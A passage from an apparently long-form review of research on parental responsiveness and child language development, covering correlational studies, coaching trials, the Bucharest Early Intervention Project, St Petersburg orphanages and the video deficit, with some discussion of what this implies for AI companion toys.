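Many studies measure how responsive or warm parents are and how well their children talk, at the same age or at different ages. Sheri Madigan and colleagues at the University of Calgary combined 37 such studies in 2019. Their definition of responsiveness, as quoted by the medical news site MDedge, is close to the usual definition of sensitivity. The correlation between responsiveness and children's language was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, about 59% of children whose parents are more responsive than average have above-average language, compared with 50% if there were no link. The correlation for parental warmth, such as affection and praise, was lower, at 0.16.

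A separate group of studies measures how much parents say. *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?* (Coffey and Snedeker, 2025) pooled 71 of these, covering 4,760 participants. The number of words, the variety of words and the length of sentences each accounted for only about 4 to 7% of the differences in children's language. Responsiveness accounts for about 7% in Madigan's analysis, so the correlations give little reason to rank it above quantity. Parents who talk a lot also tend to use more varied words and reply more often, which makes these qualities hard to separate by observation.

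These figures are modest compared with the result that made the subject famous. In 1995 Betty Hart and Todd Risley reported on 42 American families whom they had visited every month for more than two years. The variety of words parents used accounted for 53% of the differences in their children's vocabulary at age three. Campaigns to get parents talking often relied on that study, but Coffey and Snedeker found that its result was an outlier even allowing for its small sample. They point out that Hart and Risley deliberately recruited professional families and families on welfare, who differ in much more than how they talk.

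### Conversational turns, IQ and the brain

Hart and Risley spent years transcribing tapes, but most researchers now use LENA, a recorder that fits in the pocket of a child's vest. *From data to discovery* describes how LENA's software sorts a day of sound into adult speech, the child's own voice, other children, television and noise. The software then estimates the number of adult words and conversational turns, counting a turn when an adult and the child speak no more than five seconds apart.

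Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes*, used LENA to follow 146 children in the Denver area. Families made a 12-hour recording every month for six months, in most cases before the child was three, and psychologists tested the children about ten years later. The results depended heavily on age at recording:

| Age when recorded | Children | Correlation of turns with later IQ | Correlation of turns with later verbal comprehension |
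|---|---|---|---|
| 2–17 months | 51 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 18–24 months | 44 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 25 months and over | 51 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Among the children recorded at 18 to 24 months, the link between conversation and IQ fell only slightly, to 0.37, when Gilkerson and colleagues accounted for the mother's education. The link between the number of adult words and IQ weakened more, from 0.37 to 0.24. Many children start combining words at about 18 months, so conversation might be especially useful then. But the evidence that this age is special comes from 44 children, and the margin of error for their IQ result (0.16 to 0.65) overlaps with that of the older group (−0.20 to 0.35). The LENA Foundation, which distributes the recorder, paid for the study and employs three of its authors.

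Romeo, Leonard and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap*, looked for a related pattern in the brain. They recorded 36 children aged four to six over a weekend and counted the conversational turns in each child's busiest hour, which ranged from 86 to 330. Among families with similar education and income, children scored one point higher on verbal tests (SD 15 in this group) for every 11 extra turns in that hour. The children also listened to short stories, some played backwards, in a brain scanner. Children who had more turns at home showed more activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, when they heard a story they could understand.

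Romeo and colleagues calculate that this brain activity accounts for nearly half of the link between turns and verbal scores. Any lasting difference in language skill must correspond to some difference in the brain, whatever its origin, so this result doesn't establish a mechanism. Because the scans and recordings took place within three weeks of each other, they can't show whether conversation had changed the brain or children with strong language had started more conversations. Romeo and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause.

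### Genes, talkative children and recorder errors

One reason responsive parents might have talkative children is that they share genes, but twin studies suggest that genes can explain only part of the pattern in the early years. Marianna Hayiou-Thomas and colleagues (2012) followed British twins and attributed about a quarter of the differences in language to genes in early childhood, and more than half by middle childhood. Most of the remaining early differences came from circumstances that twins share. These include responsive talk, but also books, nursery and family income.

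Adoption studies give a more direct test, because adoptive parents don't pass on genes to the child. In 1981 Karen Hardy-Brown, Robert Plomin and John DeFries studied 50 adopted one-year-olds. Babies communicated better if their adoptive mothers often answered or imitated their sounds, and also if their birth mothers had scored higher on cognitive tests, so replies and genes both seemed to matter. Coffey and Snedeker cite several later studies of adopted children or teachers' speech that also found a link without shared genes, though one adoption study points the other way. There are too few of these studies to estimate how much of the usual correlation would disappear without shared genes.

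The influence might also run from child to parent, since talkative children draw more replies. In an earlier meta-analysis that Coffey and Snedeker summarise, the number of sounds a child made and the number of turns each accounted for 9% of the differences in children's language, against 4% for adult words. Gilkerson and colleagues found that turns still predicted verbal comprehension when they controlled for the child's own sounds. But the two measures correlated at 0.84, so their sample of 44 children was too small to separate them convincingly. *Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* describes a study in which Seamus Donnelly and Evan Kidd followed children from 9 to 24 months and found that turns and language each influenced the other.

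The recorder also introduces errors. Gilkerson and colleagues report that LENA identifies adult and child speech correctly 68 to 82% of the time, and that its turn counts correlate at 0.83 with counts by human transcribers. Random errors would mostly hide a real link. A more serious problem is that the software can't tell a reply from speech that happens to come next. If a father talks on the phone while his daughter babbles beside him, LENA may count a dozen turns even though he never answers her. The count therefore partly measures how much two people talk near each other, and it leaves out looks, gestures and touches. A talking toy could add more errors if the software mistook its voice for an adult's.

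Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, tried to estimate a causal effect without an experiment. They recorded 296 Australian families every six months from when the child was six months old until age four. They then gave more statistical weight to families whose amount of talk was unusual for their circumstances, so that the weighted sample resembled one in which children had been randomly assigned different amounts of talk. These circumstances included the mother's education, the parent's vocabulary and mental health, books in the home, and screen time.

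Their model estimates what all the children would have scored at age four, on a language test with an SD of 15, if they had grown up with a certain number of turns:

| Turns throughout early childhood | Turns a day at age four | Estimated language score at age four |
|---|---|---|
| Very few (5th percentile) | 126 | 97 |
| Fairly few (25th) | 445 | 100 |
| Typical (50th) | 704 | 102 |
| Fairly many (75th) | 988 | 106 |
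| Very many (95th) | 1,486 | 111 |

A child with fairly many turns is predicted to score about 5.5 points (0.37 SD) higher than a child with fairly few. Brushe and colleagues call the effects small, and the real ones may be even smaller because the study did not adjust for genes or for how talkative the child was as a baby. The reported margins of error, about a third of a point, are implausibly small, since even the average score of 296 children is uncertain by more than a point.

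### What happens when researchers coach parents?

Randomised trials control for genes and for how talkative children already are, because random assignment tends to balance both between the groups. If coached parents become more responsive and their children then talk better than those in the control group, something in the coaching caused the difference.

Michelle McGillion and colleagues (2017) tested responsive talk on its own. They showed British parents of 11-month-olds a video about contingent talk, meaning talk about whatever the baby is attending to, and asked them to practise for 15 minutes a day for a month. Parents in the comparison group learned about dental health. In *Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development* (2020), Ferjan Ramírez, Lytle and Kuhl gave parents in Seattle three personal coaching sessions. A coach played them clips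 from their own home recordings, pointed out good moments of back-and-forth, and encouraged "parentese", the slow, high, sing-song speech many adults use with babies.

Dana Suskind, who warns about AI toys, has run trials of home visits for low-income families in Chicago. She and her colleagues published a pilot in 2016, and Christy Leung, Marc Hernandez and Suskind reported on a larger group in 2020.

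| Trial | Families | Coaching | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGillion and colleagues | 142 | One month, from 11 months of age | More contingent talk; in poorer families, children said more words at 15 and 18 months | No effect at 24 months |
| Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues | 71 | Sessions at 6, 10 and 14 months | More turns; vocabulary 0.53 SD higher at 18 months | Larger vocabulary still at 30 months |
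| Suskind's pilot | 23 | Eight weekly visits, ages 17 to 36 months | More talk by parents and more varied words from children | Gains in talk gone after four months |
| Leung and colleagues | 149 | Home visits from 14 to 20 months | More and richer talk by mothers | Mothers' gains lasted to 38 months; children's language not tested at follow-up |

All four teams changed how parents talked, at least for a while, but the children's gains are less certain. In the Seattle trial, the true difference in vocabulary could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1 SD. That estimate also relies on parents ticking off the words their child says, and coaching may make parents better at noticing words. However, the researchers also counted words on the home recordings and found a larger advantage, 0.78 SD. When they followed 59 of the children to 30 months, well over a year after the last session, the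 coached group still had larger vocabularies by the parents' reports.

The sessions in Seattle ran for eight months, while the parents in McGillion's British study practised for only one, which may be why the Seattle gains lasted longer. Or the children in the British comparison group may have caught up. Almost every child learns "ball" and "dog" by the age of two, so an early lead in such words tends to shrink even if the coaching worked. Brushe and colleagues point out that Leung and colleagues didn't measure the children's language at follow-up. Without that measurement, Leung's study can't show whether lasting changes in parents produce lasting gains in children.

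Intensity seems to matter too. In 2021 Suskind, Julie Pernaudet and the economist John List published two Chicago trials together. In one, parents watched short videos at four of their baby's check-ups. The videos changed what parents believed about child development but had no lasting effect on how they behaved or how their children did. In the other, families received 12 home visits with feedback on their own recordings. Those parents interacted more with their children, who had better vocabulary, maths and social skills.

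Across 30 randomised trials of programmes that encourage sensitive, responsive parenting, children's language improved by an average of 0.25 SD, which is smaller than the best results. An improvement of that size would put the average child in the programme ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. In *The effects of parent implemented interventions*, Heidlage and colleagues (2019) found that coaching parents improved spoken language by 0.42 SD among children who had language difficulties or were at risk of them. It did not clearly improve how much the children understood (0.07 SD). Coaching may mostly help children say more of what they already know, which is useful but only part of language growth.

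### Communities where adults rarely talk to babies

Nearly all of this research comes from cities in rich countries, where parents think talking to babies is good for them. Many parents elsewhere see no point in it. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) analysed observations of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and found that people talked one-on-one to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of ten young children in a Tseltal Maya village in southern Mexico. People spoke to the children for about 3.6 minutes an hour, roughly a third of what researchers have recorded in North American homes.

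The Tseltal children nevertheless began to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages. If children needed constant responsive talk to learn a language, the Tseltal children should have been far behind. Babbling seems to follow a similar timetable in many places. Cychosz and colleagues examined recordings of 49 children from five language backgrounds and found that canonical syllables made up a substantial share of their sounds by about seven months.

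Their success rules out that strong claim, but not the weaker one that responsive talk speeds up parts of language learning. First words and first combinations are coarse milestones that almost all children reach. The trials and correlational studies mostly measure vocabulary size, which varies widely among normally developing children. Nobody has compared Tseltal and American vocabularies with a test that is fair to both, and a study of only ten children could easily miss a moderate delay.

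The amount of speech may also be the wrong measure. Casillas and colleagues found that talk came in bursts, reaching nearly four times the usual rate at its peaks. A few concentrated conversations might account for much of the children's language learning. Tseltal babies are also carried for much of the day, so a caregiver can answer a wriggle or a whimper with her body, which an audio recording wouldn't capture. Those responses may matter too, since mothers in Goldstein's first experiment improved their babies' babbling with smiles and touches.

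Comparing children within one community avoids many of the cultural differences. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied children in a Yucatec Maya village, where much of what a one-year-old hears is other people's conversation. The variety of words that adults addressed to a child at 24 months predicted her later vocabulary, but the words she overheard and the words other children addressed to her did not. This is still a correlation in a small sample, but the lack of a link with other children's speech is some evidence against the view that all contingent talk is equally useful.

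Ann Weber, Anne Fernald and Yatma Diop (2017) evaluated a parenting programme in rural Senegalese villages where custom discourages talking to babies. Caregivers in the programme nearly doubled their talk to children during play, and a year later their children's language had improved more than that of children in comparison villages. So extra talk may help even where children manage without it. This doesn't show that parents there should want the extra vocabulary, since their villages may value different skills from the ones researchers measure.

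### How much of the causal claim survives?

The evidence is strongest for an immediate effect. In experiments that held the number of replies constant, contingent replies made babies' babbling more speech-like. Coaching parents to be more responsive probably also gives young children a modest lead in spoken vocabulary, perhaps a quarter to half of a standard deviation, but that lead can disappear within months. The claim that more responsive talk, within the ordinary range, permanently raises a child's IQ or language ability has much weaker support because it rests on correlations. Severe deprivation is a separate case because a child who gets almost no responsive care loses far more than conversation.

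These modest effects limit how much good or harm we should expect from an AI companion. If Brushe and colleagues' model is right, about 80 extra turns a day from six months to four years raise a child's score by one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15. A toy that reduced a child's conversation with her parents by 40 turns a day would then lower her score by about half a point, which few studies could detect. A toy that added 40 turns would raise it by half a point at most, and only if a turn with a toy helped as much as a turn with a parent.

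It is unclear which part of a parent's reply helps language grow. The Seattle trial offers little evidence that the amount of adult talk matters, since coached parents did not say more words overall than the others. Timing has the most direct support, from the babbling experiments, and the follow-up with vowels and words suggests that babies also use what the reply contains. McGillion's trial supports relevance, because she asked parents to talk about whatever had the baby's attention. But no coaching trial has isolated a single component. The Seattle parents, for instance, learned parentese along with turn-taking, and took home a book and ideas for daily routines.

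Timing alone is probably not enough to teach words. In *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task*, Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley (2019) showed 40 Japanese toddlers, aged 14 to 17 months, a faceless animated shape on a screen. The shape jumped and beeped when an eye-tracker detected that the toddler was looking at it, and it turned to follow the toddler's gaze. In the yoked version, the shape replayed movements that another toddler had triggered. The shape then turned towards one of two unfamiliar objects while a distorted voice named that object.

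The toddlers followed the shape's direction in both versions but didn't learn the word in either. When they later heard a name, they looked at the object that had been named before, even if the name was new. They looked at that object more if the shape had been responsive, and Tsuji and colleagues conclude that contingency helps to direct attention. In Goldstein's playroom, by contrast, the well-timed reply came from the baby's own mother, who was smiling and touching the baby. Goldstein's experiment shows that her timing mattered, but it did not test whether the same timing would have worked without her.

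## What happened to children raised almost without responsive care?

Parent coaching adds some responsiveness to homes that already have plenty, and no researcher could ethically take responsive care away from a child. But the Romanian state had in effect already done so on a huge scale. In 1966 the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu banned contraception and abortion to increase the population, and parents who couldn't afford their children left them in state institutions. By 1989 more than 170,000 children lived there, according to *Anguish of the Abandoned Child* (Nelson, Fox and Zeanah, 2013). Ten years later about 100,000 still did, and a senior Romanian official invited these three American researchers to find out whether foster care would be better. Their Bucharest Early Intervention Project remains the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

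### What the institutions lacked

In a typical institution of this kind, one adult looks after 12 to 15 children. Even a kind caregiver with that many babies to feed, change and put to bed can't respond to most of their bids for attention, and she may not be on duty the next day. The best count of rotating staff comes from St Petersburg, where *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional and Relationship Experience* (2009) reports that children had 9 to 12 caregivers a week and as many as 60 to 100 in their first two years.

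*Research Practice and Policy Perspectives on Issues of Children* classes the Romanian orphanages of the 1990s as "globally depriving", meaning that children lived in very poor physical conditions and also lacked responsive care. It contrasts them with institutions that provide adequate food, medical care and toys but lack warm, responsive and stable caregivers. A child in a Romanian orphanage might therefore have fallen behind because of poor food, too little to play with, or a lack of responsive care.

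### How the trial worked

The researchers screened 187 children in all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old and averaged a little under two years. The researchers drew numbered slips from a hat to assign half of the children to foster families and half to care as usual, keeping siblings in the same group. They also followed 72 children of the same ages who had always lived with their own families in Bucharest.

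Families may choose to foster the healthiest or most sociable children, so comparing fostered children with those left behind can make foster care look better than it is. This problem weakened earlier studies. The draw from a hat avoided it by assigning children to foster care at random.

Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the team recruited 56 families, paid them and had social workers visit them regularly. The researchers also encouraged foster parents to commit to the child emotionally as well as practically. The trial therefore tested unusually good foster care.

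Ethicists have debated the trial because the researchers left 68 young children in institutions that they had reason to think were harmful. The main defence is that without the trial, all 136 children would probably have stayed where they were. The team also let the Romanian authorities move children in either group to their parents, to adoptive families or to state foster care when it became available. Some officials still believed that the state raised abandoned children better than families did. Earlier studies were too weak to settle the matter, and a new study without a control group would have left officials with the same doubts, though a critic could still ask why the team didn't find families for everyone. The researchers shared their early results with the government, which later banned institutional care for children under two unless they were severely disabled.

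Because children could change placements, the two groups' living arrangements became more alike over time. By age four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children assigned to care as usual were known to be living in an institution, and by 18 all but 13 had moved to some form of family care. Meanwhile, more than half of the foster group had left their original foster families.

The researchers nevertheless kept comparing children according to the original draw, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. If they had reclassified each child who found a family, the healthier or more sociable children might have ended up in the family group, and the old bias would have returned. But the comparison understates the difference between growing up in a family and in an institution, because most of the other children got a family later. It measures the benefit of getting a good foster family early.

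### Intelligence

Foster care raised children's scores on intelligence tests, and the advantage lasted. The first two rows below come from *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007), and the last from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022).

| Age at test | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
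|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ years | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 4½ years | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

The tests changed as the children grew, so the rows don't show how much any group gained or lost over time. Humphreys and colleagues estimated the benefit of foster care at age 18 as 9 IQ points, after allowing for a few people who scored too low for the test to measure. That is 0.6 SD on the usual IQ scale, or 0.45 SD within this group, whose scores were unusually spread out. Only 95 people from the original trial were tested at 18, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

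It is striking that the gains lasted, because the trial had ended almost 14 years earlier and gains from parent coaching can disappear within months. But the foster group did not catch up with the young adults who had never lived in institutions. Those who had, including the foster group, scored 26 points lower. Institutions may not explain the whole gap, because the abandoned children had weighed less at birth and probably also differed in prenatal care and family background.

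Children who joined foster families earlier did better. At age three and a half, those placed before 18 months averaged 94, those placed between 18 and 24 months 89, and those placed later about 80. This pattern is the main evidence for a sensitive period, a span of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect.

The results don't show a clear end to this period, although people often put it at two years. When the researchers divided the foster children at 20, 22, 24, 26 or 28 months, the earlier group scored 7 to 12 points higher than the later one each time. A gradual decline in the benefit would produce this pattern just as well as a cut-off would. Nelson and colleagues warn against treating two years as a fixed boundary.

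### Language

The effect of timing was even clearer in children's speech. *Effect of Foster Care on Young Children's Language Learning* (Windsor, Benigno and colleagues, 2011) compared 57 foster children with 60 from the care-as-usual group and 57 who had always lived with their families. The researchers tested how well the children spoke and understood Romanian at two and a half and at three and a half.

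Children placed by 15 months scored similarly to children raised at home. Those placed between 15 and 24 months were behind at the first test but had nearly caught up with the earliest group by the second. Children placed after 24 months had the same severe delays as children in institutions, even after at least a year with a family. At three and a half, only 1 of the 12 children placed by 15 months spoke more than 1.5 standard deviations below the level of children raised at home, compared with 25 of the 29 placed after 24 months.

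Windsor and colleagues also recorded some of the children playing for ten minutes. Those who had joined a family before 24 months used an average of 2.1 words at a time, compared with 1.6 for both children placed later and children in institutions. Children raised at home used 2.5. All the groups made few grammatical errors, mostly of the kind ordinary toddlers make. The children in institutions seemed to be learning language in the usual way, but much later.

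The 15- and 24-month boundaries are less exact than they sound. The earliest group had only 12 children, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and children raised at home. Age at placement also wasn't randomized. It depended mostly on how old a child was when the trial began, and children placed earlier had spent longer with a family by the time of the test. When Windsor and colleagues looked at all the foster children together, language scores declined steadily with age at placement.

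A British study of children adopted from Romania, which Windsor and colleagues summarise, found a different pattern. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution had few language problems at ages 6 and 11. Those who had stayed longer did much worse, but it made no difference whether they had stayed for seven months or three years. These children were older when tested and had switched to English, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they are a reason not to tell parents that children lose the chance to develop language at a particular age.

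The early advantage in Bucharest lasted until at least age eight, when children placed by 15 months still had language skills equivalent to their peers', according to a summary in Cambridge University Press' *Effect of foster care on language learning*. Age at placement seems to matter less by 16, when its link with IQ, growth and brain activity combined was weak and unreliable. But every foster child in the trial was placed with a family before turning three, so this doesn't show that children can safely wait longer.

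### Attachment and mental health

When the children were three and a half, the researchers assessed their attachment using the "strange situation", a procedure in which a caregiver briefly leaves a child in an unfamiliar room and then returns. A securely attached child typically goes to the caregiver for comfort, calms down and starts playing again. Nelson and colleagues report that 18% of the children in the institutional group were securely attached, compared with almost half of the foster children and 65% of children raised at home. Foster children were more likely to be secure if they had joined their foster families before 24 months.

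In 2023 the project's researchers combined 7,088 measurements taken between the ages of two and a half and 18. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* gives the average effect of foster care on each outcome:

| Outcome | Average effect of foster care |
|---|---|
| Failing to seek or accept comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | 0.61 SD fewer symptoms |
| IQ | 0.39 SD higher |
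| Being too ready to approach or go off with strangers (disinhibited social engagement disorder) | 0.35 SD fewer symptoms |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 SD larger |
| Anxiety and depression | 0.22 SD fewer symptoms |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | No clear effect overall (0.15 SD fewer symptoms) |
| Alpha activity in the brain | No clear effect (0.06 SD higher) |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | No clear effect (0.05 SD fewer symptoms) |

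The largest benefit was in how children related to caregivers, which the foster programme was meant to improve. But caregivers supplied much of the information about symptoms, and foster parents may describe their children more generously than institutional staff do. The effect on IQ doesn't have this problem, since psychologists tested the children directly.

Foster care did not reduce ADHD symptoms, which suggests that attention problems have other causes or begin before most of these children were placed with a family. Using brain scans, Nelson and colleagues found more white matter, the insulated fibres that connect brain cells, in the foster group than in the institutional group, but no more grey matter. Aggression and rule-breaking fell in the foster group, but only in adolescence.

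Adolescents who had stayed with their original foster family also scored 0.37 SD higher on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity than those who had moved. Stability may have helped them, or families may have found it harder to keep children who were already struggling. The researchers found no difference between the groups when the children entered the trial, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

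### Was it the caregiving?

A foster family gives a child many things at once, so the trial alone can't show that responsive care raised IQ. Humphreys and colleagues looked for the cause with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The project had filmed each child with a preferred caregiver at ages two and a half and three and a half. Observers rated how sensitive, stimulating and warm the caregiver was, and how flat or detached they seemed.

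Foster children received better care by this measure, and children who received better care had higher IQs at 18. In the model, quality of care accounted for 4.4 of the 9 points, or 49%. When the researchers replaced it with attachment security, that accounted for 6.4 points, or 71%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because good care also makes a secure attachment more likely, so their effects overlap.

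These percentages are much less certain than the 9-point benefit. The draw from the hat determined which children got foster care, but not which of them got a sensitive foster mother or became securely attached. A bright, lively toddler may draw warmer care from adults and also score well at 18 for reasons unrelated to that care. By the time the researchers assessed attachment, the foster children were already ahead on cognitive tests, so quicker development might have helped them become secure, as well as resulting from that security.

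The rating of care also mixed sensitivity with stimulation, so it can't distinguish a caregiver who responds to a child from one who gives the child more to do. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that better nutrition, schools or neighbourhoods could explain part of the gain. They tested whether the gain came through height, weight, head size or the body's response to stress instead, and none of these explained a significant share of it, which is modest evidence against a purely physical explanation.

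In *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues found that among children living in institutions, those who received better care had better-formed attachments, even after accounting for cognitive level. This comparison holds housing, food and neighbourhood roughly constant, but staff may have given more attention to the children who were easiest to bond with.

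### Changing the staff in St Petersburg

A more direct test of responsive care would change only how the adults in an institution behave. A Russian and American team came close to this in three St Petersburg orphanages for children up to four, known as Baby Homes. The children already had adequate food, medical care and toys. But they rarely saw the same caregiver two days running, and staff worked briskly and responded little to what a child was doing.

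The first home carried on as before. In the second, the team trained caregivers to be warm, follow the child's lead and respond to her signals. The third home received the same training. It also cut groups from 10–14 children to 5–7, gave each group two main caregivers, and stopped moving children to new wards as they grew. Its staff set aside two hours a day to play with their group without interruption.

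Hawk, McCall and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience*, analysed the development of 285 children. The clearest comparison involves those who arrived from hospital in their first three months and had never lived with a family. The table shows how many more points a month they gained in each changed home than in the unchanged one, on scales where 15 points is about one SD:

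| Area of development | Training only | Training and stable staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Communication | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Social and emotional | 3.3 | 5.3 |

In the unchanged home, babies fell further behind in communication and social skills every month. Training alone roughly stopped that decline and sped up cognitive development. Adding stable staff further improved social and emotional skills, but did not reliably improve cognitive skills beyond what training had achieved. Hawk and colleagues conclude that sensitivity matters more for early cognitive development and consistency more for social and emotional development.

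The study supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because training alone changed the caregivers less than the same training combined with stable staffing. In the first year, observers rated only the caregivers in the reorganised home as more responsive than those in the unchanged home. The home with training alone received higher ratings than the unchanged one only in the second year, partly because ratings in the unchanged home fell. Children in the reorganised home therefore had more sensitive caregivers as well as more consistent ones, and shared those caregivers with fewer other children. Any of these differences could have produced the extra social gains.

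The team also chose which home received which programme, so the comparison is not a randomised trial. With only three homes, a good director or a difficult year in one of them could affect the results for every child there. Babies in the two changed homes also started about one standard deviation lower in social skills, which left them more room to catch up. Even so, this study comes closer than the Bucharest study to isolating the effect of responsiveness, because the children improved without leaving the institution for a family.

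### How far the results apply to AI

The Bucharest trial shows that a lack of human care harms children and that they recover better if they get a family early. This only partly supports the argument that children who spend their early years with AI companions will suffer similar harm. If parents let a machine replace most of their care during a child's first two years, the trial's results would be a good reason to expect serious damage.

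A child who has a family and an AI companion is in a very different position, because she still has a few adults who know her, hold her when she cries and come back the next morning. The trial compared children who got a family early with children who mostly got one later, so it can't show what happens when a child with a family also has an AI companion.

If missing care caused the whole 26-point IQ gap at 18, and harm rises in proportion to the hours of care lost, we can make a rough estimate for children with AI companions. A toddler who is awake for 12 hours a day and swaps half an hour of her parents' attention for a machine would lose only about one point. But harm probably isn't proportional to hours lost. A well-loved child might lose an hour of attention without any effect, or the lost half-hour might do more harm than this estimate suggests because it would have included the best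 conversation of her day.

The Tseltal children begin to talk on time although adults say little to them, which is another reason not to equate less talk with deprivation. Their caregivers carry them for much of the day, whereas the Romanian children lacked both close contact and conversation. The Romanian delays therefore can't show what a loss of talk alone would do.

The trial also doesn't show whether a machine would have helped the children who stayed in institutions, because no group received one. An AI companion might have been better than nothing, even if much worse than a foster mother. Small amounts of attention can help children who get very little. *Not by bread alone*, an Indian study summarised in *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, reported that orphanage children became more active and responsive with a structured 90-minute play session.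 The cognitive gains from training alone in St Petersburg also suggest that babies can benefit from responsive care even when their caregivers keep changing.

In both programmes, however, the responses came from people who could see, touch and pick up the child. A talking toy has the same voice every morning, which shift workers cannot match, but a toy that responds only to words would have offered least to the children who most needed a response, because they said almost nothing. When Windsor and colleagues recorded 23 children from the institutional group at three and a half, two of them produced no more than three utterances in ten minutes of play.

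## Why do toddlers learn less from a recording than from a live person?

Murray and Trevarthen compared how babies react to their mothers live and in recordings. A similar comparison can show what a live person adds to learning. In the best-known experiment of this kind, American babies heard an unfamiliar language.

### Mandarin lessons for nine-month-olds

In their first months, babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language. Between six and twelve months, they become much worse at telling apart sounds that the people around them don't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of hearing a foreign language could reverse this decline, and whether the speaker had to be in the room.

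They randomly assigned 32 nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to hear either Mandarin or English. Each baby was due to attend 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, about five hours in total. In each session, a native speaker sat about a metre away, read from children's books for ten minutes and played with puppets, a train and stacking rings for fifteen. Four speakers took turns. They used parentese, often looked the babies in the eye and called them by name.

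The researchers then tested the babies on two Mandarin syllables that English-speaking adults find hard to tell apart. The syllables begin with the consonants spelled "q" and "x" in romanized Chinese. A loudspeaker repeated one syllable, and each baby learned to turn her head when it changed to the other, because a mechanical toy would then start to move. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The babies who had heard Mandarin averaged 65.7%, and those who had heard English averaged 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language since birth. Some took the test as late as 12 days after their last session and showed no sign of forgetting.

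Kuhl and colleagues played another 32 babies DVD recordings of the same Mandarin speakers, books and toys. Half watched films shot from where a baby would sit, so that the speaker seemed to look at the viewer. The other half heard only the sound. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard English, even though the recordings contained about 50,000 syllables and the live sessions only 33,000.

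A shortage of speech therefore can't explain why the recordings failed. The size of the difference is less certain because only 10 of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group finished the sessions and the test, compared with 15 of 16 in the film group. If the babies who coped worst with the live sessions dropped out, those who remained may have been unusually good learners.

### The social gating hypothesis

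Kuhl (2007), in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, proposed the social gating hypothesis to explain this result. Babies can learn which sounds matter in their language partly from how often they hear each one. Kuhl suggests that the brain systems for dealing with other people control whether this learning happens. This would keep babies from spending effort on irrelevant sounds such as birdsong and slamming doors. Kuhl limits the claim to natural speech, because babies in simpler experiments have learned from two minutes of recorded syllables.

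She suggests that a live speaker might help by exciting babies or by giving them more information. Babies in the live sessions, unlike those in the other groups, watched the door expectantly before their tutor arrived. The tutors also looked at whatever they were naming. A baby who follows a tutor's gaze to a toy train may find it easier to pick out the word for "train" in foreign speech.

Attention alone doesn't explain the results well. On a scale from 1 to 5, observers rated babies' attention at about 3.5 in the live sessions, compared with 2.8 for the films and 1.5 for audio only. The babies who watched the films paid much more attention than those who only listened, but learned no more.

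Conboy, Brooks and colleagues (2015) add in *Social Interaction in Infants' Learning of Second-Language Phonetics* that a baby's general attentiveness was unrelated to her learning in the Mandarin study. They filmed 17 babies with live Spanish tutors and counted how often each baby looked back and forth between the tutor and a new toy. Later recordings of brain activity showed stronger signs of having learned a Spanish sound contrast in the babies who did this more often. This supports the idea that gaze carries useful information, although a sociable baby might both look at people more and learn speech faster for other reasons.

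Babies don't seem to need a live person for everything they learn. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes one experiment in which babies regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which one-year-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after listening to a CD.

The Mandarin experiment also can't show which feature of the live speaker mattered, because the DVD removed her replies, her use of the baby's name and her physical presence all at once. In 2007 Kuhl asked whether babies might learn from a live television link or a sociable robot. Researchers have since tried both, and the video link is the simpler case because the teacher is still human.

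### How large is the video deficit?

Learning from video is poorer in many tasks besides speech sounds. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons of video with face-to-face teaching for children from birth to six. The table gives the average video deficit in standard deviations:

| Comparisons | Video deficit | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.41 to 0.66 |
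| Children under three | 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.77 |
| Children aged three and over | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Finding a hidden object | 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| Imitating an action | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.76 |
| Learning language | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.41 |

Overall, the average child who learns from a live person does better than about 70% of children who learn from video. From age three, that falls to about 60%. The true deficits may be smaller, because Strouse and Samson found signs that studies with large effects were more likely to be published. The Mandarin experiment is also unusual because its deficit, which they put at 1.39 SD, was the largest of all the language results they collected.

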